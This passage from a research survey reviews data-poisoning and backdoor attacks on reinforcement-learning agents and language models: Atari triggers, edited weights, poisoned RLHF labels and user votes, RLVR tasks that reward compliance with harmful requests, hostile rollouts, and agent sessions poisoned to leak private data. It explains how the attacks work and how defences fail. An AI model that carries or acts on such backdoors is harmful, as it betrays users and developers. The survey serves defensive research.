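SleeperNets' success rate on Highway Merge fell from 100% with unlimited rewards to 1.5% with limited ones. Q-Incept stayed below 5% on CAGE-2 when it did not alter the recorded actions, so most of its strength comes from altering them. Q-Incept's normal return was close to that of the other attacks in most environments but lower in Pacman, at 583 against 666 and 671, although Pacman runs varied widely.

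The differences between games fit the theoretical result that large gaps between good and bad actions protect a learner. A Breakout agent can often stand still for several steps without hurting its score, so an attacker can easily train it to do so. In Highway Merge, a badly timed merge ends the episode in a crash. The agent also learns that task quickly, and because all its rewards are positive, the attacker cannot impose a penalty.

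Rathbun and colleagues tested state sanitization, a defence that compares each screen with a set of clean ones and removes whatever looks unusual. At its best setting, it reduced Q-Incept's success rate to 18% while the agent kept a high return. The researchers then gave the attacker the same sanitizing procedure. Some of the trigger survives the cleaning, so the attacker trained the agent to respond to what was left, and no setting then stopped the attack without ruining the agent's play. This second attack requires the attacker to know which defence the developer will use.

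### Tampered components and edited weights

The attacks above all assume that someone can alter the data inside a training run. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, looked for ways to plant a backdoor without breaking into the developer's machines. Their first attack alters the rollout buffer, the code that stores observations, actions and rewards until the next update. Developers often download this code as part of a library and seldom read it. The altered buffer detects the trigger and changes the data before the network learns from them.

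Across six Atari games, attack success was 97% to 100% in Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider, but only 23% to 31% in Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. The backdoored agents' normal performance ranged from 76% to 100% of a clean agent's. Vyas and colleagues argue that the attack defeats any defence based on retraining, because retraining with the same library plants the backdoor again. They did not test this, and the argument fails if the developer retrains with a clean copy of the library.

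Their second attack edits the weights of a finished PPO agent and needs no training data. An attacker could download a published model, alter it and upload it again under a similar name. The edit uses one neuron in each layer to form a path that stays inactive on normal screens and forces the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears. The attack's success rate was above 99% in all six games, and without the trigger the agents kept 85% to 100% of their original performance.

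The team tested these edited agents against BIRD and SHINE, two defences designed for backdoors in reinforcement learning. In Breakout, the defences brought agents poisoned with TrojDRL back to average scores of 275 and 330, but agents with edited weights scored only 17 and 5. Because the edit happens after training, this experiment concerns the risk of downloading finished models rather than learning from a hostile environment.

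Comparisons between these papers are unreliable. Vyas and colleagues measured 27% success for TrojDRL in Breakout, while Rathbun and colleagues measured 99% for the same attack in the same game, even with its rewards limited. The two teams used different training set-ups and measured success differently, and either difference could account for much of the gap.

### Opponents built to lose

Developers sometimes train game-playing agents against opponents they have downloaded. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), Liu, Cullen and colleagues built a backdoor attack into such an opponent. The attacker cannot read or change the victim's observations, rewards or network, and the opponent can only make legal moves.

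Most of the time, the opponent plays to win. Occasionally it makes a short series of moves as a trigger, and a small network infers the victim's next moves from the screen. If these match the sequence the attacker wants to plant, the opponent switches to a second policy, trained to lose as quickly as possible. In Boxing, it stops punching and moves its head into the victim's fist. Once the victim has gained a set amount of reward, the opponent plays to win again. Over many games, the victim learns that responding to the trigger with the planted moves earns reward.

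These rewards are genuine under the rules of the game, so a check for falsified values would find nothing. In the theory's terms, the attacker influences which states follow the victim's actions but does not change the rewards.

The abstract reports that 3% data corruption gave a peak success rate above 90% and cut returns by 80%. Both results are close to the team's best. The 3% is the chance, during ordinary play, that the opponent starts the trigger sequence. Since the sequence lasts several steps and may lead to a period of deliberate losing, the share of steps affected is probably higher. The next table shows PPO results at that setting. A convolutional network (CNN) sees only the last ten frames, while a long short-term memory network (LSTM) also retains information from earlier ones. In the last column, the victim faces an opponent that spends 30% of its steps on the trigger.

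| Game | Network | Trigger success | Return without trigger | Return with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | CNN | 34.4% | 15.3 | 9.4 |
| Pong | LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | CNN | 35.0% | 87.6 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 13.1 |
| Surround | CNN | 67.3% | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Surround | LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |

The results for DQN follow the same pattern, with success between 31% and 86%. In Boxing, Liu and colleagues also compared their attack with BackdooRL, an earlier method in which the attacker builds the victim's policy directly. BackdooRL had a success rate of 93.6%, slightly more than the 91.3% that the opponent achieved through its moves alone.

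Liu and colleagues describe the attack as stealthy because the training curves of a poisoned and a clean Pong agent with an LSTM look alike. With a CNN, however, the normal return in Pong fell from 18.9 without an attack to 15.3 at a trigger probability of 3%, a drop of about 19%. At a trigger probability of 1%, the return was 18.8 and trigger success was nearly the same as at 3%, so the attacker could avoid most of the drop by poisoning less.

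As a defence, the team trained a poisoned Surround agent for another 128,000 steps against normal opponents, but trigger success fell only from 83.2% to 69.5%. Training the victim against a variety of opponents from the start did not prevent the attack either. A practical weakness of the attack is that the opponent must track its own reward and switch between policies. This requires more than an ordinary network file, so someone who inspects the package might notice the extra code.

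### Changing behaviour without a trigger

Several teams have studied attackers who know very little about the learner and want to affect its behaviour at all times. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the attacker alters rewards without knowing the environment, the algorithm or the network's weights, and can change them only by a limited amount per step, per episode and over the whole run. The attacker aims to produce a policy that performs badly in general, and the motivating example is a user who gives malicious feedback. The team tested its attacks on DQN, PPO and SAC in simple control problems and simulated robots.

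Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked under similar limits but pushed the learner towards a policy chosen by the attacker. They report success with small budgets against several leading algorithms. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, let the attacker alter both rewards and transitions, using samples to estimate which changes bring the learner closer to the harmful policy. They tested this in a maze, which is much closer to the small environments used in theoretical work than to a website.

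*Execute Order 66* (2022) reports a failed attempt at a different kind of attack, which used one Breakout agent to calculate small changes to the training data for another. The second agent did not learn the intended misbehaviour, even though the attacker had altered all of its training data. The paper tentatively attributes the failure to the two agents being at different stages of training and having started from different random weights. False rewards may carry over more easily because all of these algorithms try to maximise reward, while changes calculated for one network can depend on its particular weights.

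When untargeted poisoning makes an agent perform badly, a developer could easily blame unsuitable settings or an unlucky run. None of these experiments shows how often developers would make that mistake.

### Relevance to large language models

These agents most resemble language models in their learning rule. PPO and GRPO both reinforce actions that did better than expected, and neither checks whether observations or rewards have been tampered with. The experiments therefore make it plausible that someone could plant a backdoor in a language model through reinforcement learning. They are much weaker evidence of how much poisoned data this would take.

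TrojDRL's poisoning rate of 0.025% amounted to 20,000 altered states. The same share of the roughly 54,000 rollouts that Yang and colleagues collected for their browser agent would be about 14 rollouts. An Atari agent also has only a few possible actions, so, unlike a language model, it will often try the attacker's chosen action by chance and receive the false reward. And because it receives a reward at each step rather than one for the whole rollout, an attacker can place the false reward at the exact step when the trigger appears.

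Q-Incept also requires the ability to rewrite recorded actions. A website operator cannot do this, though a volunteer who contributes rollouts might try. The cryptographic check that Jaghouar and colleagues use should catch a substituted action, because the model being trained did not generate it. SleeperNets relies on large rewards, which are impossible when the verifier awards only 0 or 1.

The attacker in *Fox in the Henhouse* more closely resembles a website operator who lets only the preferred route through a site succeed. But that attacker, an opponent in the game, saw every move and could reward the victim immediately, whereas a website operator sees only what the model does on the site, and the reward comes at the end.

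In the games, the easiest habits to plant were those that barely reduced the agent's reward. The same may hold for language models, since the phrase that Blagoev and colleagues taught their models did not affect the score. Liu and colleagues also found that networks with longer memory were more vulnerable in every game they tested, and suggest that such networks are better at linking an action to a later reward. Language models might be vulnerable for the same reason, since they can usually refer back to much of a rollout, but Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional and LSTM networks.

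## Poisoning experiments on the rewards and feedback of language models

Developers have to construct a language model's reward. One of the two main ways is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and PPO or a similar algorithm reinforces the high-scoring ones. An outsider who supplies comparisons, votes or prompts can change what the reward model learns, but usually cannot write or directly score the answers that the language model produces during reinforcement learning.

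In the other method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests on it. RLVR does not use votes, so false votes have no effect. An outsider can still contribute tasks, each with a prompt and its correct answer. If several parties share the work of training, an outsider can also contribute whole rollouts.

### Dishonest annotators

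Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an annotator who tries to plant a backdoor in a model, so that a secret trigger makes it obey any harmful request. The annotator writes harmful requests containing the trigger and marks the more harmful of two answers as the safer one. The researchers simulated this by altering a public set of about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic and training Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

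False labels on 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) were enough to corrupt the 7-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell from 73% to 42.5%, so it scored the harmful answer higher more than half the time. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, so a routine test would have found nothing wrong.

The language model itself was harder to corrupt. After PPO, the backdoor appeared only when the attacker had altered about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. The reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only if the language model produces one, and the annotator cannot write the answers. Extra false labels help partly because the developer reuses the annotators' prompts during reinforcement learning, so the model trains on more prompts that contain the trigger. Rando and Tramèr assume this reuse and assume that nobody checks the labels. They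 think 5% is probably impractical for a real attacker, though 3% was enough for a backdoor limited to one harmful topic.

Once planted, the backdoor worked on subjects that the poisoned data did not cover, which did not happen with imitation training on the same data. Reinforcement learning therefore made the backdoor broader in scope, though harder to plant.

*PoisonBench* (2024) is a benchmark of how vulnerable language models are to poisoned data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) point out that studies of poisoned preference data typically assume an attacker who controls both the question and the answer. They asked what an ordinary user could do.

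### One user with prompts and votes

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* has a normal account on a chat service that periodically trains on its users' votes. The attacker can choose the prompts and vote on the answers, but the model writes every answer.

The attacker therefore needs prompts that lead the model to give the false answer about half the time. A positive vote teaches the model little if it always gives that answer, and there is nothing to vote for if it never does. Suitable prompts were easy to find. The text the attacker wanted appeared in 43% of GPT-5's answers, 47% of Qwen 2.5-7B's and 68% of Zephyr-7B's. The team used GPT-5 only for this check and did not train it.

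For the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues assembled 2,000 feedback records, each containing a prompt, an answer and a positive or negative vote. The attacker supplied 200 of them, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. They trained Zephyr-7B on these records with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which raises the probability of answers with positive votes and lowers it for answers with negative votes. KTO uses no reward model and generates no new rollouts, so the votes affect the language model directly.

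The team tested the result in two ways. In a multiple-choice test, the model picked between a true and a false statement. In an open test, it answered a question freely and GPT-4o judged whether the answer contained the false claim.

| What the attacker taught | False option chosen, multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | 65% (5% before) | no lasting effect |
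| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | no lasting effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

Scores on a general knowledge benchmark hardly changed, so ordinary capability tests would have missed the attack.

Only the coding attack worked at this scale in the open tests, which are closer to real use. For the invented animal and the false news, the model went back to its earlier answers even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 records. In a preliminary run where the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 records, 16% of open answers contained the false claim. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does, such as writing careless code, than to overturn what it knows.

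The training method also mattered. With Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the poisoned choice appeared in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open answers. The 11% is far below the 65% for KTO, although the paper describes the two methods' results as comparable.

The experiment depends on several assumptions about how votes enter training. The team did not run a live service, but simulated the records such an attacker would leave behind. All of the attacker's votes reached the training set, with no limit on votes per account and no removal of near-identical prompts. One user also supplied a tenth of all the feedback. The team relaxed this last assumption in a further test with false news, which was also multiple-choice. Adding 100 poisoned records to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false statement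 from 34% to 73%.

### How real reactions become a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on reactions from its public chatbot. Users can attach a heart to an answer, and about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The team assembled a million examples, 10% of which had a heart, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that an answer would receive one.

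They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three rewards at once: this heart score, plus helpfulness and safety scores learned from annotators. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the best one. Helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the heart score had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 by 28%, from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. The model's helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively.

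Training on hearts also made the model say goodbye more often. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users tend to react at the end of a pleasant conversation. "Bye" appeared in 0.72% of messages from the version trained without hearts and in 2.8% of those from the version with the highest weight on them, which in some conversations said goodbye on every turn. No one attacked this system, but a twofold difference in how often users reacted was enough to change the behaviour of a 70-billion-parameter model.

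That difference allows a rough estimate of what an attacker would need. If 0.1% of messages receive a heart, it takes about 100 million messages to collect 100,000 hearts, the number of positive examples in Meta's training set. Suppose 0.72% of those messages share some feature. They would normally receive about 720 hearts, so an attacker could double their rate by adding about 720 more. These false hearts would touch fewer than one message in 100,000 but make up about 0.7% of the positive examples, because hearts are far more common in the training set than in ordinary traffic. The estimate assumes that nothing filters out the false hearts and ignores the restraining effect of the helpfulness and safety rewards.

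The heart model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since users rarely reward a refusal. Meta's team tried filtering the data with a lightweight safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, so they left the adversarial examples in and relied on the safety reward to counteract them. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts. OpenAI's excessively flattering GPT-4o update of 2025, which a later section covers, also raised concerns about learning from users' votes.

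Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, show why malicious feedback is hard to separate from honest feedback. They studied the praise and complaints in users' follow-up messages in two large public collections of conversations. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused, and in one collection many of these users were trying to bypass its safety rules. A filter that looks only for approval of harmful answers would therefore catch many people who do not intend to poison anything.

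Such feedback was unreliable for training even without an attacker. Using KTO to reinforce praised answers and discourage criticised ones raised Mistral-7B's score on a benchmark of short questions from 3.09 to 3.88 or 5.08, depending on the collection, but lowered Vicuna-7B's score on a harder benchmark from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3. Part of the problem was recognising feedback, since GPT-4o-mini correctly classified only 55% of user turns as praise, complaint or neither.

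### Poisoned tasks with an intact verifier

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor without altering the verifier or any reward. Their attacker adds tasks to a training set, for instance by publishing a dataset that a developer later downloads. Each poisoned task combines an ordinary problem, such as a maths question, with a harmful request. The prompt also includes a rule that a refusal ends the whole response. A model that refuses therefore never answers the maths question and earns 0, while a model that complies and solves the problem earns 1. The verifier checks only the maths, and does so correctly.

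Guo and colleagues call these rewards asymmetric, and GRPO's advantage calculation turns the asymmetry into strong pressure on the model. If one rollout in their groups of eight complies and solves the problem while the other seven refuse, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The rollout that complied gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each refusal gets about −0.38. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces the rare harmful answer, and the next group is likely to contain more of them. Once seven of the eight comply, the one remaining refusal gets an advantage of about −2.65.

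This process needs at least one rollout that complies. Safety training makes harmful answers rare but doesn't eliminate them, and the prompt's wording elicits some. When the team skipped the step of selecting tasks on which other open models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, the attack's success rate on one benchmark of harmful requests fell from 64.5% to 47.8%.

The team added 200 poisoned tasks to sets of about 8,000 maths, 13,000 science and 10,000 coding problems. The abstract gives the poisoning rate as under 2%, but 200 tasks are about 2.4% of the maths set and 1.5% of the science set. The table shows the results for maths, where harmful answers are those the model gave when the trigger was present.

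| Model | Harmful answers, clean training | Harmful answers, poisoned training | Maths accuracy, clean | Maths accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9% | 38.1% |

Across all five models and three subjects, the mean rate of harmful answers was about 69% after poisoned training (the abstract gives 73%) and 15% after clean training. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' safety scores were within 0.6 points of the cleanly trained models' scores. A developer who checked only task accuracy and ordinary safety tests would probably have released the model.

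A request counts as successful in the harmful-answer rates if any of eight attempts produced a harmful answer, so the rate for a single attempt can be much lower. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score for harmful behaviour rose from 0.05 to 0.35.

The team also compared three ways of planting a backdoor, using only poisoned data in each. Imitation training needed about 50 examples to match the effect of 200 under RLVR, and RLHF gave the weakest results. But the RLVR backdoor generalised better, succeeding on 82% of harmful agent tasks and coding requests unlike those in training, against 39% for imitation training with 200 examples. Against two defences designed for backdoors, it still succeeded 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 28.5% and 23.5% for the backdoor from imitation training. Together with Rando and Tramèr's results, this suggests that reinforcement learning tends to teach a general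 willingness to comply, whereas imitation ties the behaviour more closely to the training examples.

A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model gave harmful answers 84% of the time after poisoned maths training, and slightly more often when it reasoned for longer.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger requires lengthy instructions. This is the attack's main weakness, because a targeted search can find such instructions more easily than a single odd word. The poisoned tasks also combine a school-type problem with a harmful request, a pattern that someone reading the dataset might well notice. The experiments did not include such a review.

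### Poisoned rollouts from other participants

In Blagoev and colleagues' experiments, hostile participants write their own rollouts, so they need neither tasks nor votes. Participants exchange rollouts, score them and update their own copies of the model. Four participants, one of them hostile, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters.

Blagoev and colleagues distinguish two ways of dividing rollouts among participants. In a horizontal arrangement, every participant writes some of the rollouts for every prompt. In a vertical arrangement, each participant writes all the rollouts for its own prompts, so a hostile participant controls whole groups of rollouts.

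The team tried two defences. In the first, each participant uses its copy of the shared model to check the rollouts it receives, and rejects any containing a token that was not among the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. In the second, a separate 14-billion-parameter model reads each rollout and sets the reward to zero if the rollout looks malicious. The table shows what honest participants' models learned.

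| Attack | Without a defence | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a fixed phrase | nearly 100% of answers within 40 iterations | works | works |
| Teach a false sum | about 90% of relevant answers | fails | works only after about 50 iterations |
| Import an outside code library | over 50% of answers | works | works |
| Lengthen correct answers | more than doubles their length | fails | fails |

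The token check fails on the false sum because the model itself sometimes rates the wrong digit as plausible. With the judge, honest models learned the false sum at first and later unlearned it, so a run that ended early could have kept the error. The abstract claims that the defences prevent everything except the length attack. That claim is too strong for the token check, and it holds for the judge only in long runs.

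Neither defence stops the length attack, because the attacker samples the shared model many times and submits the longest correct answer, which passes any test of whether the model could have written it. Blagoev and colleagues suggest limiting answer length for each task. They also suggest making generation exactly reproducible, so that others can check a rollout by regenerating it, but they did not build this. It would stop the length attack only if the attacker could not choose the random seed, since otherwise the attacker could try many seeds and submit the longest answer, which would still match when regenerated.

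In a separate test, the judge let through only 3.75% of answers with the inserted phrase and 1.54% of those with the false sum, but it also rejected about a quarter of correct, honest solutions. A 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 96% of honest solutions but missed 37% of the inserted phrases, often because it did not mention them in its reasoning. The attackers in these experiments did not know about the defences, and the team notes that an attacker who did could write text to persuade the judge.

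Withholding the correct answers from participants did not weaken the two attacks that the team tested without them. A hostile participant can generate several solutions, take the most common result as correct and build the attack on it.

### Share or number of poisoned items

Hillel and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned records, because 100 of them had a large effect among 10,000 ordinary ones. Guo and colleagues likewise found that the effect of 200 poisoned tasks changed little as they enlarged the clean dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports a similar pattern in pretraining, which the next section covers.

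Rando and Tramèr's results suggest the opposite. Their attack worked less well with two passes over data with 3% false labels than with one pass over data with 5%, although the model was trained on more false labels in total (about 2,550 against 2,130). They infer that the rate of false labels matters more than the number. But the test is weak because they never changed the dataset's size, and repeating the same labels may have less effect than adding new ones.

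The results are easier to reconcile if we consider whether honest data contradict the poisoned data. Ordinary feedback about other subjects does not correct a false claim about an invented animal, which is the explanation Hillel and colleagues suggest for their own result. Similarly, clean maths problems do not lower the advantage of a harmful answer in a poisoned group, because the problems belong to other groups. Adding clean data therefore gives little protection in these cases.

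In Blagoev and colleagues' horizontal arrangement, by contrast, honest and hostile rollouts compete within each group. Their analysis suggests that the attack works best when half of a group is poisoned and should still succeed at 20%. In their experiments, it failed when the hostile share was very low. In the vertical arrangement, where the attacker writes whole groups, the false-sum attack lost little strength as the hostile share fell. Risk in GRPO therefore depends on the hostile share within each group, and the share of the whole dataset can be a misleading measure of it.

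A fixed number of poisoned tasks also has a fixed effect only if the model practises on each task the same number of times, however large the dataset. Guo and colleagues went through their data five times, so 200 poisoned tasks produced about 8,000 rollouts no matter how many clean tasks there were. A developer who trains for a set number of steps on a much larger dataset would reach each poisoned task less often, perhaps never. The experiments do not show how much this would weaken the attack.

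Larger models were not clearly harder to poison within the range that these teams tested. Rando and Tramèr needed to falsify about 5% of labels for models of both 7 and 13 billion parameters. Among Guo and colleagues' Qwen models, the rate of harmful answers fell from 74% at 3 billion parameters to 64% at 14 billion, a modest decline that might reverse in another family of models. Blagoev and colleagues report that their attacks also work at 3 billion parameters. The largest model poisoned in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how models many times larger would respond.

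## Poisoning experiments on the web pages, tools and text that agents learn from

Outsiders can also influence a language model's training without supplying votes, tasks or rollouts. Agents that browse the web or call tools read text written by strangers, and developers often train new models on records of earlier agents' sessions. If someone alters a page or a tool, an agent may act on the altered text while collecting data. The record of that session then enters a training set, and the next model learns the behaviour the attacker induced along with useful skills.

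Public text gives attackers an earlier opportunity to poison a model. Before developers teach a model to answer questions or use tools, they pretrain it to predict the next token in a very large collection of documents, much of it copied from the web. Anyone who publishes a page might add to that collection.

### Prompt injection and poisoning

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads during a task, such as a product page, and the model follows them as though the user had written them. This does not change the model's weights, so a new session without the page is unaffected. Poisoning does change the weights, so every copy of the model has the resulting behaviour, which may persist after the page is gone.

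Fendley and colleagues also count an attack as poisoning only if it targets training or fine-tuning. Other researchers use the word more loosely. *Trojan Horse* (2026) applies "environment poisoning" to malicious instructions on pages that an agent visits after training, which is prompt injection under the definition above. Shahriar and colleagues also count attacks on a deployed agent's memory as poisoning.

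Memory is a borderline case. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes agents that save material after each session and retrieve some of it in later ones, so text injected once can mislead them many times. The weights don't change, however, and deleting the saved material removes the effect, which is easier than removing poisoned behavior from the weights.

An injection grows into poisoning when a developer trains on the session in which it worked.

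### How a compromised page becomes training data

*Malice in Agentland*, by a team mostly from the software company ServiceNow, tested this conversion alongside two more familiar attacks. Each attack aimed to plant a backdoor that made the agent send a user's private information to an outside server and then continue its task. The main experiments trained a "student" model by supervised fine-tuning on recorded sessions, and only a follow-up test used reinforcement learning.

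The team used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, the agent handles customer-service requests with tools that look up and change orders. In WebArena, it operates a browser on self-hosted websites. The team measured how often the agent leaked data when the trigger was present and how many ordinary tasks it completed.

The three threat models differ in what the attacker controls:

- In direct data poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the recorded sessions.
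- With a backdoored base model, the attacker publishes a compromised model, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
- In environment poisoning, the attacker controls only a page or tool that the data-collecting agent, or "teacher", will use.

Environment poisoning is the new attack. For τ-Bench, the attacker controlled one tool and added instructions to the text it returned. For WebArena, the attacker hid instructions in web pages so that the agent would see them but a person would not. The attacker never touched the dataset and had to rely on the teacher model to follow the instructions.

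The web version also had to get past two automatic filters. Hundreds of agents running on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explored the sites without set goals. A second agent then wrote a goal to explain each session, and a third kept only the sessions that fit their goals. Compromised sessions still made up 2.3% of the data.

| Environment poisoning | Tool use (τ-Bench) | Web (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|
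| Student model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Poisoned examples | 200 of about 4,000 | 1,242 of about 54,000 |
| Leaked data before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Leaked data after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.7% |
| Ordinary tasks completed before | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed after | 43.8% | 16.3% |

The "before" figures show that the students were already open to prompt injection, but fine-tuning made them far more so. The result is narrower than the usual idea of a backdoor. At test time, the team showed the students the same injected text that the teacher had seen, so an attacker would still have to put that text in front of the finished agent. The experiment does not show whether the students also became more likely to follow other injections.

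Task performance did not reveal the poisoning. A student fine-tuned on clean τ-Bench data completed 41.7% of ordinary tasks, about the same as the poisoned student. For WebArena, the team compared the poisoned student only with the model before fine-tuning, which could do almost nothing, so this comparison would not reveal a moderate loss of skill.

### How many recorded sessions an attacker needs

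Direct poisoning let the team vary the number of poisoned examples. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples among about 4,000 had no effect and 80 made the agent leak data in 1% of tasks, but 100 raised the rate to 97%. In the web setting, it took at least 225 poisoned examples out of about 45,000 to have any effect, and 454 produced a 99% attack success rate.

Larger students leaked data more often. With 5% of the τ-Bench data poisoned, a 3-billion-parameter student leaked data in 47% of tasks, while students of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters did so in nearly 100%. The 7-billion-parameter student, trained only on poisoned retail sessions, also leaked data in 82% of airline tasks, compared with 1% for the 3-billion-parameter student.

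The choice of trigger and malicious action also mattered. At a 5% poisoning rate, a trigger made of natural-looking text worked 98% of the time, compared with 8% for a random-looking string of similar length. In another test, the team replaced the leak with an action it classes as denial of service, in which the agent abandons the task and goes to the attacker's website. This worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of tasks. Users would soon notice that, whereas a leak is much easier to miss because the agent can still finish its work.

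*Malice in Agentland* slightly overstates how consistently poisoned models match clean ones. On τ-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter student completed 35.4% of tasks after training on data with 5% direct poisoning, against 41.7% after clean training. With margins of about 2.6 points on each figure, the gap could be chance. A developer who has only the poisoned dataset cannot make this comparison, and would see an improvement from the 22.6% the model scored before this training.

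### Safeguards that failed

The team ran four guardrail models, which classify text as safe or harmful, over the training data. Against direct poisoning, none flagged more than 8% of the poisoned examples. The best on τ-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, also flagged 52% of the clean examples, because customer-service conversations often include addresses and card numbers.

Guardrail models often missed environment poisoning, although it should be easier to catch because the injected instructions remain in the recorded session. AprielGuard flagged 69% of the poisoned web examples with no false alarms, but caught under 10% on τ-Bench. Two of the other models did worse than before and flagged none of the poisoned examples in either setting. The team thinks the injected text misled the guardrails as well as the agent.

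The team argues that even AprielGuard's filtering would leave enough poison for the attack to succeed. At a 69.3% detection rate, about 380 of the 1,242 web examples would remain. That is more than the 225 at which poisoning first had an effect but fewer than the 454 that gave near-certain success, and both thresholds come from direct poisoning with a different trigger. The team did not test this by retraining a student on the filtered data. The argument is stronger for τ-Bench, where the most sensitive filter would leave 158 of 200 examples, well above the 100 that sufficed for direct poisoning.

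Two guardrails that monitored the agent after training did little better. On WebArena, one lowered the leak rate from 92% to 85%, and the other made no clear difference.

The team tried to remove the base model's backdoor with more training on clean data, the remedy a developer would try first. After up to 5,000 clean examples, the agent still leaked data more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena. A detector that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena ones. The detector compares activity with a sample of normal behaviour, and the available samples did not resemble the test tasks closely enough.

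The follow-up test used GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter τ-Bench student trained on data that was 5% poisoned. The GRPO training used 200 clean retail tasks and rewarded only task completion. After three passes, ordinary task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the leak rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so there were no leaks to penalise. Even if it had appeared, a reward for completion alone would not penalise an agent that leaked the data and then finished the task.

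### 250 documents in the pretraining data

An attacker who poisons pretraining text knows much less about how the finished model will work, and the poisoned text is diluted by billions of other words. Researchers had usually assumed that this dilution made large models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption directly.

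The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models were trained on far more clean text. Each dataset also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. In separate runs, the team trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. It repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

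Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but attacks with 250 worked at every model size. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates visibly damaged text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The backdoor also appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of how much clean text the model trained on in between.

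In smaller experiments, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. In one, the team resumed pretraining of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

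The model needed more poisoned examples when each training batch contained many of them, possibly because poisoned examples have to appear in a certain number of separate updates. Further training of the English-to-German model on clean text alone slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been distributed.

Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, and its harm is limited. The team did not test whether its pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In its account of the study, Anthropic adds that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into a training set at all, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

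### From web text to an agent's commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, also studied whether poisoning survives later training, but with a much more dangerous behaviour. Their attacker wants a command-line agent, which operates a computer by typing commands, to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can add text to the pretraining data but knows nothing about the model, its later training or the format of its conversations.

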